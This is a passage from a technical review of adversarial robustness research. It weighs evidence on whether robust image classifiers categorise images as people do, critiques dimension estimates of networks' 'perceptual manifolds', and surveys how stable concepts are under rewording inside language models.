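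The existence argument doesn't need people to be perfectly robust. If a class were spread evenly over the cube, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues implies that fewer than 1% of its images could keep their label under all changes up to an ℓ2 distance of 1. So if people kept their labels on even 1% of photographs at that distance, the class could not be spread evenly. If they kept their labels on half the photographs at a distance of 6, roughly the usual limit for ImageNet, the density U would have to be at least 10^50. U is probably that high, but this bound adds little, because the boxes that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew around photographs of seeds already imply a far higher density, even at 32×32 pixels.

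We could learn more from human vision about the smooth generators of Fawzi and colleagues, because their theorem applies even to images that fill no volume. If people kept half their labels at a distance of 6, a generator of natural images would need a smoothness constant L of at least 4.4, where a larger L means a less smooth generator. But a generator with 100 latent numbers needs an L of about 9 anyway to make pictures that are typically 130 apart. The human evidence would rule out only generators with L below 4.4, which need more than about 430 latent numbers to make pictures that far apart.

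Human robustness is therefore good evidence, though not proof, that the theorems don't rule out robustness on natural images at small budgets. It gives no support at an ℓ2 budget of 30, because people's own labels change there. It also can't show that a network could learn a robust concept from labelled photographs. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that people learn from much richer experience, use vision for many tasks besides naming objects, and represent scenes in three dimensions. Any of these may be necessary for human robustness.

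## Do robust networks sort images as people do?

Adversarial training keeps a network's labels stable close to natural images, but it doesn't determine where one category should end and another begin elsewhere in image space. Two equally robust networks can therefore label an unfamiliar picture differently, and people may disagree with both.

### Two robust classifiers that disagree

Suppose two numbers describe each picture of an animal. One measures the shape of its head and the other the texture of its fur, and each runs from −4 (most catlike) to 4 (most doglike). Pictures of real cats all lie within 1 of the point (−3, −3), and pictures of real dogs within 1 of (3, 3). Classifier A labels a picture "dog" when the shape number is above zero, and classifier B does so when the texture number is above zero.

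Both classifiers label every real animal correctly. Every real animal is at least 2 away from both boundaries, so both classifiers are robust to any change shorter than 2. But they disagree whenever the two numbers have opposite signs, which happens in half of all possible pictures. At (3, −3), an animal with a dog's head and a cat's fur, A's label is "dog" and B's is "cat".

Training against larger changes wouldn't determine how a network labels the hybrid animal. The cats and dogs are about 6.5 apart at their closest, so no classifier can withstand every change longer than about 3.2. Even at that limit, a classifier's labels are fixed only within about 4.2 of either centre, and the hybrid is 6 from both.

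Both classifiers use features that people recognise, so we have to show people the hybrid to find out which classifier they agree with. We can't infer this from the classifiers' gradients or robust accuracy.

### Images made to provoke disagreement

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, turned this idea into a general test by showing people images on which two models confidently disagree. A person can agree with at most one of the models, so at least one must differ from people. Unlike ordinary attacks, the method doesn't assume that the change to an image is too small to alter its true label.

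In their first experiment, they started from random noise and adjusted it until, for example, network A labelled it a 7 and network B a 3. They scored each image by the smallest of four numbers:

- A's probability for 7
- 1 − A's probability for 3
- B's probability for 3
- 1 − B's probability for 7

If A gives 7 a probability of 0.9 and 3 a probability of 0.05, while B gives 3 a probability of 0.8 and 7 a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.8. Golan and colleagues made such images for every pair of nine digit classifiers, aiming for a score of at least 0.75. They then showed 30 people 720 of these images and 100 ordinary digits. The participants rated how likely each digit was to be present, and could rate all ten at zero.

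When two ordinary networks disagreed about an image, people usually saw nothing meaningful in it. When one of the networks had been adversarially trained with an ℓ2 budget, the image showed traces of a digit, and people tended to read it as that network did. Generative classifiers, which learn what images of each class look like rather than only how to map images to labels, matched people's judgments even more closely. When one disagreed with an ordinary network, people almost always saw the digit the generative classifier had chosen.

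A second experiment tested how well seven classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs predicted 60 people's ratings. A hybrid of the generative and ordinary approaches predicted them best, followed by the two adversarially trained networks and then the ordinary ones. On the controversial images alone, the hybrid was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks. An ordinary network gave the best predictions for unaltered photographs, so a network can agree well with people on familiar images and poorly on unfamiliar ones.

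In both experiments, the average of the other participants' ratings predicted a participant's ratings better than any classifier did. Reznik and colleagues also report that images designed to make robust networks disagree were often unrecognisable to people. In an interview in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, Kriegeskorte says that such an image reveals a weakness in both models, and that the usual finding is that "all our current models are wrong".

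Unrecognisable images are a limited test of where a network's categories end, because classifiers learn to tell objects apart rather than to distinguish them from meaningless patterns. A better test would use images that people can classify.

### Four robust networks and sixty people

In 2026, Reznik and colleagues searched for controversial images, which two networks would label differently. They used BigGAN, which can generate pictures from a mixture of classes. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted 128 numbers that control a picture's appearance and two that set the mixture. It tried 22 candidates at a time and moved towards the more controversial ones, for up to 500 rounds.

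The study used four ImageNet networks adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L are convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, and ViT-B and Swin-L are transformers. On a sample of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, their accuracy under strong attacks ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%.

The networks form six pairs. For each pair, Reznik and colleagues used all 56 ways of assigning the two networks different target classes from a list of eight, which included golden retriever, lion, container ship and race car. For each combination, they ran the search at least eight times and kept the three most controversial images, for a total of 1,008. Each network was in the targeted pair for 504 of them.

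Sixty people then judged 168 images each, so each image was judged by ten people. Participants had unlimited time to choose between the two target labels, and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

On the images made to target it, each network predicted people's choices about as well as a coin toss: 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B. The majority view of the other nine participants predicted the same choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

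Confusing images can't explain this result. On images that all ten people labelled the same way, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When participants said they were certain, the networks scored between 48.0% and 52.6%, while other people's majority view was right about 93% of the time.

Reznik and colleagues also measured the correlation between how strongly each network favoured a label and how confident people were. The scale runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. The two convolutional networks showed weak correlations of 0.10 and 0.15. The transformers' scores did not differ significantly from 0.

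### How the choice of images affects the scores

The four scores were bound to average about 50%, because each participant's choice matches exactly one of the two networks that the image targets. The reported scores average 50.0%.

But the design did not force an even split between the networks. If one of them had placed its boundaries where people do, it could have scored about 86%, leaving the other three with an average of 38%. Reznik and colleagues checked this by simulating participants whose choices followed one network's preferences, with realistic variation, and that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The even split among real participants therefore means that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others.

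The scores show that all four robust networks disagree with people on some pictures, just as a successful attack shows that an adversarial example exists. They don't show how often the networks disagree with people, because the experiment used only the best three results from at least eight searches, each of which could examine up to 11,000 candidates. A network could agree with people on nearly every picture BigGAN makes and still score 50% if the searches found the rare exceptions.

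For a fairer comparison, Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust networks from the top of RobustBench's ImageNet ranking. They left out close relatives of the networks they had used to make the images, so they had not searched for these 17 networks' particular weaknesses.

| Who predicts a participant's choice | Images | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four networks | Made to target that network | 48.6% to 51.3% |
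| One of the four networks | Made to target two of the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| One of the 17 other networks | All 1,008 | 60.7% to 73.2%, average 67.3% |
| Another participant | Same images | 81.3% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | All 1,008 | 85.9% |

A single participant is a better standard for a network than the majority, because a majority vote cancels out individual quirks. Guessing would give 50% agreement, and the 17 networks scored a little over halfway between that and the rate at which two people agree.

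This comparison is also somewhat biased. Two robust networks had already disagreed on these images, so other robust networks may find them difficult too. Agreement on randomly chosen BigGAN pictures would probably be higher than 67.3%. The comparison also favors people, because nobody can search for images on which two particular people disagree. Reznik and colleagues accept that individuals may have hidden weaknesses of this kind.

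The 17 networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people, so they do not seem to share a single non-human way of sorting these pictures. We would expect this if training does little to determine where the boundaries lie in this part of image space, as in the cat and dog example.

More robust networks did not clearly agree more with people. Across the 17 networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's agreement with people and its accuracy under attack, its accuracy on ordinary images or its size. With so few networks, though, only a correlation of about 0.5 or more would have been significant. They also didn't test ordinary networks, so their study can't show whether adversarial training brought the boundaries closer to human ones. Golan and colleagues' results suggest that it did for small images.

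The experiment shows a failure of global match on pictures that people classify clearly and consistently, so we can't dismiss it as a disagreement over static. But the experiment doesn't support the idea that high-dimensional geometry makes a match impossible, because the participants saw the same high-dimensional images and mostly agreed on how to categorize them.

### Different images that a network treats as the same

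Networks can also ignore differences that matter to people, as Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits showed. In the example with two numbers, classifier B is robust but ignores head shape, so it cannot distinguish a dog from an animal with a cat's head and a dog's fur.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested for this with model metamers, which are images that a network treats as equal to a natural one. They recorded the activity at one stage of the network for a photograph, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. All later stages also respond in nearly the same way, and the network gives both images the same label. If the network ignores only what people ignore, people should also recognise the object in the adjusted noise.

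In each experiment, about 20 people sorted the images into 16 categories. They recognised metamers from the early stages of ten ordinary networks well, but their accuracy fell to near chance for metamers from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture.

Adversarial training made the metamers significantly more recognisable for all five robust networks in the main test. Training on images with random changes of the same size did not, so exposure to altered images is not enough. But people still recognised late-stage metamers from the robust networks less well than natural images. Asking people to choose from 16 options probably made the metamers seem more recognisable than they were, since people can do better than chance even on severely distorted images.

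Feather and colleagues then examined whether more robust networks have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 vision networks, the correlation between robustness and recognisability was 0.73, but it came mostly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but a higher robustness score doesn't reliably do so.

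In another comparison, two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but people recognised the metamers of one much better. The less recognisable metamers came from VOneAlexNet, whose first layers imitate the brain's primary visual cortex. This comparison may be unreliable because VOneAlexNet's robustness may be overstated. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2026) excluded seven VOne networks from a later study, *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, because standard attacks did not work properly on them.

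How well people recognized a network's metamers closely tracked how well other networks recognized them. This suggests that many of the differences a network wrongly ignores are specific to that network. It also fits the results of Reznik and colleagues, whose networks did much worse on images made to target them than on images made to target other networks.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) also supports this explanation. Late-stage metamers of single networks remained unrecognisable, but metamers made to match several networks at once could look natural and recognisable, presumably because this keeps the procedure from relying on features peculiar to any one network.

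The results also depend on how researchers search for such images. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free method to find images that a network treats as equivalent. For the late stages of an ordinary network, other networks recognised these images far better than metamers. An unrecognisable metamer, like a controversial stimulus, therefore proves that a mismatch exists, but it doesn't show that most equivalent images look like noise.

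### Brain responses, similarity and shape

Adversarial training does improve some other measures of agreement with people. *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy* (Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere, 2025) compared how well an ordinary and a robust version of a network that recognises spoken words could predict activity in the human auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound. The two versions were about equally accurate for natural sounds.

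Skrill and colleagues then made artificial sounds for which the two versions' predictions of brain responses were uncorrelated, and played them to six new people in a brain scanner. The robust version's predictions remained accurate, while the ordinary version's accuracy fell to nearly zero. The sounds were designed to distinguish the two versions without favouring either, so this is strong evidence that robust training helped this network.

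The evidence from vision is less direct. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, ordinary and robust networks predicted people's brain scans about equally well, but faint adversarial changes shifted the ordinary networks' predictions much more. The study presents this as evidence that the robust networks are better models of the brain. But real brain responses may shift too, as the monkey's did in Guo and colleagues' experiment.

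Robust training can also help a network judge which images look alike. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) applied adversarial training to CLIP, a network that links images with text. Without further training on similarity judgements, the robust version measured perceived similarity better than existing methods. But a network and a person can agree on how alike two pictures are and still draw the line between categories in different places.

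Hoak and colleagues asked the reverse question, whether more human-like networks are more robust. They compared 144 networks on 105 Brain-Score tests, which measure similarity to biological vision and performance on visual tasks. A network's average score for human-like behaviour explained about 6% of the variation in robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25/255, and practically none at 1/255. The larger budget is a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet.

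Scores on some individual tests were more closely related to robustness. Networks that relied on shape when shape and texture conflicted tended to be more robust, as did networks whose responses to texture resembled those of the brain. Because the study compared existing networks, it can't show whether teaching a network to rely on shape would make it robust, or whether adversarial training produces both the reliance on shape and the robustness.

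None of these measures directly tests where a network's categories end. Reznik and colleagues suggest that generative classifiers may do better on such a test because they learn what the members of each class look like, which could help them classify images far from the training photographs. They cite work from 2024 in which classifiers built from text-to-image generators relied on shape much as people do and made errors similar to theirs. Golan and colleagues' results with digits and small photographs also support this suggestion, but whether generative classifiers place their boundaries closer to people's on ImageNet remains untested.

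## Do machine concepts cover far more of image space than human ones?

The pictures Reznik and colleagues used were all recognizable, but most images in image space look like static. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues searched that space for images that a network confidently labels "cat". They concluded that the network's concept covers exponentially more of the space than the human concept, and that this is why adversarial examples exist. On their account, adversarial examples come from the shape of the regions a network learns, not from the space itself, so better training could remove them.

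### Searching static for cats

Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above a threshold, such as 80% in their ImageNet tests. This set is the confident part of the class's acceptance region and, despite its name, need not be a smooth surface.

A random point in the cube may not be in this set, so they search for members:

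1. Fill an image with static by drawing every pixel value at random between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient of the logarithm of the class's probability, and move the image a small step in that direction.
3. Reset any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 to the nearest limit.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the probability reaches the threshold, then stop.

This is an attack with no perturbation budget. Salvatore and colleagues used it to gather up to a million images per class. They left out networks that hide their gradients, because searching those would have taken too long. The search also failed for two combinations of network and class, including the horse class of Bartoldson and colleagues' network.

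### Two ways to count dimensions

The first estimate, the participation ratio, measures how evenly a set of images varies across directions. Principal component analysis gives the variance λ of the images in each direction, and the participation ratio is

(sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

Suppose the images vary in at most four directions:

| Variance in each direction | Calculation | Participation ratio |
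|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4²/4 | 4 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2²/2 | 2 |
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 12²/84 | 1.7 |

In the last row, the images vary in all four directions, but mostly in one. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes the ratio as a soft count, because a direction with very little variance hardly changes it. The ratio can never exceed the number of directions in which the images vary.

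The second estimate of a region's dimension, d, comes from the distances r₁ and r₂ between each image and its two nearest neighbours in the sample. The ratio r₂/r₁ exceeds a value μ with probability μ⁻ᵈ, so d can be estimated from the observed ratios. The second neighbour is typically 41% farther away than the first in two dimensions, 3% farther in 24 and 0.02% farther in 3,060. The method needs exponentially more images as d grows, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their high estimates of d as lower bounds.

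### Thousands of dimensions against ten or twenty

Measured by participation ratio, the region of image space that an ordinary network assigns to a class extends almost evenly in every direction, while photographs of that class vary in only a few directions.

| Images | Values per image | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Perceptual manifold, most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
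| Perceptual manifold, ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Perceptual manifold, ordinary ImageNet network | 150,528 | over 130,000 |

The nearest-neighbour estimate is about 24 for CIFAR-10 photographs and at least 150 for the most robust networks. CLIP, a network that links images with text, gave similar results to the ordinary ImageNet network. Its confident matches for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters both looked like noise.

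Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. A square with sides of 2 holds four unit squares, but a cube with sides of 2 in 3,060 dimensions holds 2^3060 unit cubes. Salvatore and colleagues therefore use the term "exponential misalignment" when networks confidently assign to a concept exponentially many inputs that people would exclude. If the region a network classifies as "cat" fills so much of the space, every picture of a dog must lie close to it.

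This explanation predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, none of them trained to have low-dimensional regions, and found that the dimension fell as robust accuracy rose. A set of ImageNet networks showed the same trend.

The images found by the search also became more recognisable as robustness increased, but only for some classes. For a network with 43% robust accuracy, the images of every class looked like noise, and the participation ratio ranged from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs. A network with 60% robust accuracy produced recognisable dogs and horses, with ratios of 307 and 289. A network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. On ImageNet, the most robust networks produced textures and parts of objects.

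Even in robust networks, the region a concept covers extends mostly in directions unlike those in which real photographs vary. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of each and found them barely more alike than chance. Photographs vary most in broad, smooth patterns, while the images from ordinary networks have equal amounts of coarse and fine detail, as static does. Images from robust networks are closer to photographs in this respect but don't match them.

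### A formula for the distance to a concept

The second prediction is that static lies farther from a region of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues measured how far the search had moved each image. The squared ℓ2 distance was about 600 (a distance of about 24.5) for the regions of lowest dimension and fell towards zero as the dimension rose.

They explain the pattern with a toy model in which the region is a solid ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a static image is about

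(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

Each value of the static image and of the ellipsoid's centre is a random number between 0 and 1, and the squared difference between two such numbers averages 1/6. The ellipsoid has no extent in D − d directions, so the squared differences there add up to the first term. In the other d directions, the static image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid extends to its effective radius R, the root mean square of its half-widths. The second term is the square of any remaining gap.

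For CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, the formula gives:

| Dimension d | Effective radius R | Squared distance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 or more | 510 | 22.6 |
| 250 | 6.5 or more | 470 | 21.7 |
| 3,060 | 22.6 or more | 2 | 1.4 |
| 3,060 | 0.5 | 490 | 22.1 |

The third row shows the effect that Salvatore and colleagues describe. But the region in the last row has the same dimension and is as far from static as a ten-dimensional one. A region comes close to static only if it is also very wide. A 3,060-dimensional ellipsoid that fits inside the cube of possible images has an effective radius of at most about 0.5, so the short distance in the third row requires an ellipsoid that extends far outside the cube. Real regions are not ellipsoids, and an irregular one could come close to everything without leaving the cube, but the formula doesn't cover that case.

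The formula also can't give a squared distance above D/6, or 512, but the largest measured values were about 600. The search finds a route to the region that may not be the shortest, and it tends to push pixel values to their limits, which makes the route longer.

### How much of the dimension comes from the static?

Every image in the sample began as static, which varies equally in all directions. In an ordinary network, the search moves each image only a very short distance, so the final images are almost as spread out as the starting images. Their participation ratio will therefore be close to the maximum whatever the region's shape.

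We can check this by calculating the participation ratio of unmodified static. Chun and colleagues show that the usual estimate of this ratio is biased when the number of images is limited. For N images of pure static with D values each, the estimate is about D/(1 + D/N). A million such images would score about 3,063 at CIFAR-10's image size and about 130,800 at ImageNet's. The ordinary networks' "cats" scored about 3,060 and a little over 130,000, so this measure does not distinguish them from unmodified static.

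The two predictions are therefore not independent. The participation ratio stays high if the search moves an image only a short distance, but it can fall if the search has to move the image far, because the image then loses much of its original randomness. Both results may reflect only how easily the search can raise a network's confidence.

An informal replication, a blog post with a link to its code, supports this explanation. When its author started the search from images of a single uniform colour instead of static, the participation ratio was about 3 and the nearest-neighbour estimate was about 13. Three numbers determine a uniform colour, so a set of such images has a participation ratio of at most 3 before the search begins. The author calls the post an early version and doesn't treat 3 as the true dimension. The result shows how strongly the estimate depends on the starting images.

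The result would change again if we sampled an ordinary network's cat region using real photographs. Nearly all the photographs it confidently labels "cat" show cats, so the participation ratio would be about 10, the same as for the human concept.

Still, the search shows that wherever it starts in the cube, these networks confidently label a nearby image "cat", though people would see only static in both images. When Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search for trucks, starting from photographs of other classes, the distances were slightly shorter than those from static and strongly correlated with them.

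### An earlier measurement from photographs

Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) measured the same kind of region in *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, starting from photographs instead of static. Fort and Ganguli worked on both this paper and the 2026 one. The team took a training photograph from a class other than the target and allowed it to change only along d randomly chosen directions. They then searched this slice of image space for an image that the network placed in the target class with at least 50% probability.

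The method relies on a rule about when flat shapes meet. In three-dimensional space, a random line and a random plane usually meet because their dimensions add up to three, while two random lines usually miss each other. So if slices with d dimensions reliably meet the cat region in a D-dimensional image space, that region has an effective dimension of about D − d. For a well-trained CIFAR-10 network, slices of fewer than 72 dimensions reliably met the region for every class, so each region's effective dimension is above 3,000. Fort and colleagues also report that the choice of starting images made no difference.

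This answers part of the objection about static, but the method has a similar weakness. It measures how large the region looks from the starting image, and a region looks larger when it is closer. A high measured dimension may therefore mean mainly that the region is close.

But Fort and colleagues also found that, among wide residual networks of different sizes, those with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to random noise and to 15 kinds of image corruption. Dimension also rose with training set size and network width, and it was lower in networks trained on random labels. Averaging the predictions of several networks was an exception, since it improved accuracy but lowered the dimension.

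None of these tests used adversarial attacks, so they don't contradict the trend across the 18 networks. But they do show that a lower dimension doesn't always go with a better concept. All the well-trained networks in the earlier study had regions of nearly full dimension, and the differences among them may not mean the same thing as the large drop that comes with adversarial training.

The two papers also give different participation ratios for photographs in a CIFAR-10 class, about 260 in the earlier paper and about 10 in the later one. The figure of 260 can't be right, because the same passage reports that about 98 directions account for 90% of the variance, which limits the participation ratio to at most 98/0.9², or about 121.

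### Dimension, volume and closeness

In the strict mathematical sense, every network's region has the full 3,072 dimensions, however robust the network is. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so if the probability for one image is above the threshold, it is also above the threshold for all images close enough to that one. The region therefore contains a small 3,072-dimensional ball around each of its members.

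Human concepts also have full dimension. If someone would still see a cat after any change of up to 8/255 to each value in a photograph, that person's concept of a cat contains a 3,072-dimensional box around the photograph. Robustness requires full dimension in this sense. The sampled images spread less evenly in robust networks, but evenness is a different property from dimension.

A concept can spread evenly in every direction and still fill very little of image space. For example, two small cubes with sides of 0.1, in opposite corners of the cube of possible images, each vary equally in all 3,072 directions, so each has a participation ratio of 3,072. Yet each fills only one part in 10^3,072 of the space, and they are 44 apart, almost twice the distance between two images of static. If a network were confident of "cat" only in one cube and of "dog" only in the other, its concepts would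 have the highest possible dimension, but no small change could turn an image it confidently classified as a cat into one it confidently classified as a dog.

Robustness doesn't always require low-dimensional concepts, although Salvatore and colleagues suggest it does. One network in their own results withstands the standard attacks on 43% of images, even though its frog region has a ratio of 3,016.

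A region can also be near almost everything and still have a very small volume, for example if it consists of thin threads running through the whole space. By the formula that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use for targeted attacks, if a region fills a share V of the cube, at least half the cube lies within ℓ2 distance √(ln(1/V)/π) of it. For a region that fills one part in a million, that distance is 2.1.

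The formula implies that if typical static were 24.5 away from a robust network's region, that region would fill less than one part in 10^818 of the cube. This limit is not established, because the search may have missed closer points, but it illustrates how a robust network could be confident about far less of the space.

Even without these estimates, we know a standard classifier's concepts cover more of image space than human ones, because the classifier has to label static and people don't. The new finding is that networks also assign high confidence to images that are nearly static.

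The extra image space that machine concepts cover can't by itself explain adversarial examples, since a network that labels all static "truck" could still be perfectly robust around photographs. A network's fragility depends on how close the mislabeled regions come to photographs, and the total size of those regions doesn't determine that distance.

### Photographs are a small part of the human concept

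The comparison with photographs makes the human concept look smaller than it is. Salvatore and colleagues searched for any image the network would accept, but they used only photographs to represent the human concept. People also recognise cats in drawings, in negatives and through heavy noise.

Suppose we put a 32×32 photograph of a cat in the middle of a 64×64 picture and fill the border with static. People still see the cat. Assume that the photographs have a participation ratio of 10 and that each of their pixel values has a standard deviation of 0.25. The photographs then contribute a total variance of 192 and the borders contribute 768. The participation ratio of the whole set is

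(192 + 768)² / (192²/10 + 9,216/12²) = about 246

With a border that enlarges the picture to 128×128, the ratio is about 4,060. A similar test in the informal replication gave about 250 for the human concept with both estimates.

These examples were chosen to raise the estimate, just as starting from static raises it for networks, so they don't show that the human concept is as large as a network's. But they do show that the figures of 10 and 20 describe collections of photographs, not everything that people would accept as a cat. Nobody has measured the dimension of that larger set, so we can't use the gap between 250 for the best networks and 10 for photographs to judge how far those networks still are from people.

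A fairer test would use the same search method for machine and human concepts. Gaziv and colleagues came closest with their test of animal pictures made from static, but people had to choose one of nine labels, so we don't know how many of the pictures they would otherwise have accepted as animals.

### A property that training can change

Most of these criticisms don't explain the trend across the 18 networks. Salvatore and colleagues used the same kind of static and essentially the same search for every network, so the choice of starting point can't explain why the ratio falls from about 3,060 to about 250. Robust networks require larger changes to the static before they give a confident classification, and in some classes those changes produce something people recognise. This fits the earlier evidence that gradients of robust networks look meaningful.

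The trend doesn't show that high dimension causes fragility. Adversarial training could make a network less sensitive everywhere in image space, including on static, and that would lower the dimension of its regions. A test of causation would have to lower the dimension without training on attacks, then measure whether robust accuracy rises.

*CCAR* (2026) comes closest to such an experiment. Its training method assigns each class a limited set of the network's internal features and penalises activity outside that set, without generating attacks. This reduces the dimension of each class inside the network, as measured on natural inputs, but a class that is compact there can still include huge numbers of noise images. The paper therefore doesn't test whether smaller regions in image space make a network more robust.

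Salvatore and colleagues present their result as the diagnosis of a problem that may be fixable. The theorems of 2018 derive limits from the distribution of the data, and some of those limits hold for every classifier. The shape of a perceptual manifold, however, depends on the particular network, and existing methods have already changed it by a factor of about twelve, though they weren't designed to. If the diagnosis is right, training has to overcome the effects of high dimension, and nothing in the argument implies that it can't.

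## Does the argument carry over to language and abstract concepts?

The impossibility theorems need only a set of inputs, a distance between them and a probability distribution over them, so in principle they could apply to text as well as pictures. The difficulty with text is the distance, because a word can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel's brightness can.

### What counts as a small change to a text?

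The smallest edit to a text replaces, inserts or deletes one character. Unless the old and new characters look identical on screen, a careful reader can see the difference. For language, a robust match therefore has to mean agreement under changes that preserve meaning, rather than changes too small to notice, and there is no agreed way to measure meaning.

Researchers often count edits instead. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the Levenshtein distance, which is the minimum number of characters one must replace, insert or delete to turn one text into another. This distance is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" to "the drug is safe" is a small edit, but it reverses the claim. A paraphrase can replace every word without changing the meaning.

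Many successful attacks on text classifiers change the meaning of the text. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) combined several automatic methods for altering texts to fool classifiers, then checked the results by hand. Only about 15% of the successful changes fully preserved the meaning. About a quarter were negations, such as changing "did not have a soundtrack" to "did include a soundtrack". In such cases, the classifier's new answer may be correct. The problem is smaller for images, where most of the successful attacks that Bartoldson and colleagues checked left the original label correct.

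*Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how sensitive language models are to wording, avoids the problem by judging edits by their effect on the task. An edit preserves the meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the text still contains the information needed to find it. For example, a math problem about a car's speed keeps its meaning if the car is changed from red to blue. But this definition requires an answer key. People often disagree about the right answer for abstract concepts such as fairness or harm, so it can be unclear what a model's concept would have to match.

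### What concentration would require of text

Mahloujifar and colleagues' theorem for Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two inputs differ, seems best suited to text. If a classifier errs on 1% of texts and the words are independent of each other, an attacker can cause errors on 99% of texts by changing 96 words in a 1,000-word text, or 960 in a 100,000-word text. For a 20-word sentence, the guarantee holds only if the attacker can change 14 words, which usually produces a different sentence.

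Words in real texts are far from independent, since a text made of independently chosen words would be gibberish. The theorem's general form needs only concentration, but that is also a strong condition. For any set containing half of all texts, nearly every other text would have to be within a few word changes of a text in the set.

Suppose half the texts in a collection are in English and half in French, each 1,000 words long. Turning an English text into any of the French ones means changing nearly every word, so almost no French texts are within 500 word changes of an English one, and the collection is not concentrated. Texts in one language and on one subject might be, but finding out would require measurements like those Mahloujifar and colleagues suggested for images, which later researchers carried out.

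Inside a language model, the geometry is again high-dimensional, because the model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, often thousands long. But someone who controls only the text can reach only the points that correspond to actual tokens. Attacks on language models succeed anyway, so here too models can be vulnerable even when the theorems' conditions don't hold.

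### How stable are concepts inside language models?

*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines the concept of truth in ten openly available language models. It tests how well a small classifier can tell true statements from false ones using a model's internal activity. The classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, the score was at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original wording.

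Haller and colleagues then added typos and stray punctuation to the statements, rearranged their word order or translated them into French and Spanish. The less familiar the new wording was to the model, the lower the score tended to be. Translation lowered the score even when the text did not become less familiar. The decline was about as steep for questions the model normally answered correctly as for the full set. Negating the statements did not lower the score.

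Haller and colleagues trained a new classifier on each altered set, so the decline was not simply a failure to transfer from one wording to another. They acknowledge that some of the altered sentences were unnatural. But nobody searched for the most damaging typo. These tests measure average agreement on unusual inputs, and image networks often pass such tests even when they fail under attack.

Transfer can fail much more sharply. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports that an "honesty" direction in the internal activity of five models separated the two kinds of response almost perfectly on the original questions, with scores above 0.999. On paraphrased questions, the scores fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

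Other concepts are more robust. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) found that rewording a query had no effect on what classifiers could read from Llama 3.1. In Gemma 2, rewording did have an effect, but it faded towards the middle layers. Translating the query into some languages still lowered the classifiers' scores.

A model may also contain a stable concept without using it much. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) studied seven relations between words, such as "opposite of", in four models. It ranked attention heads, the components that carry information between words, separately by how much they affected the model's answers and by how consistently they responded to the same relation across languages and question formats. No model had a head in the top five of both rankings.

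They then added each group's activity to the model as it completed an ambiguous prompt ending in "salty". When the activity came from open-ended English questions about opposites, both groups made "sweet" much more likely. When it came from multiple-choice questions, the influential heads raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 percentage points, because they had carried over the question format. The consistent heads still raised the probability of "sweet", by 35 points. So finding a human-like concept inside a model does not prove a feature match, since other components may produce the answers.

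The tools for reading concepts can be fragile too. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared the features that sparse autoencoders extract from a text before and after a small edit. Replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active features, while changing one token to disrupt the features as much as possible changed 70% to 80%. Yet simple classifiers applied to the model's own activations misidentified the text's general topic or tone at most 4.5 percentage points more often after the attacks. The broad concept survived, but the attacks targeted the autoencoder's features, and an attack on the concept itself might have done more harm.

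### From labelling cases to choosing them

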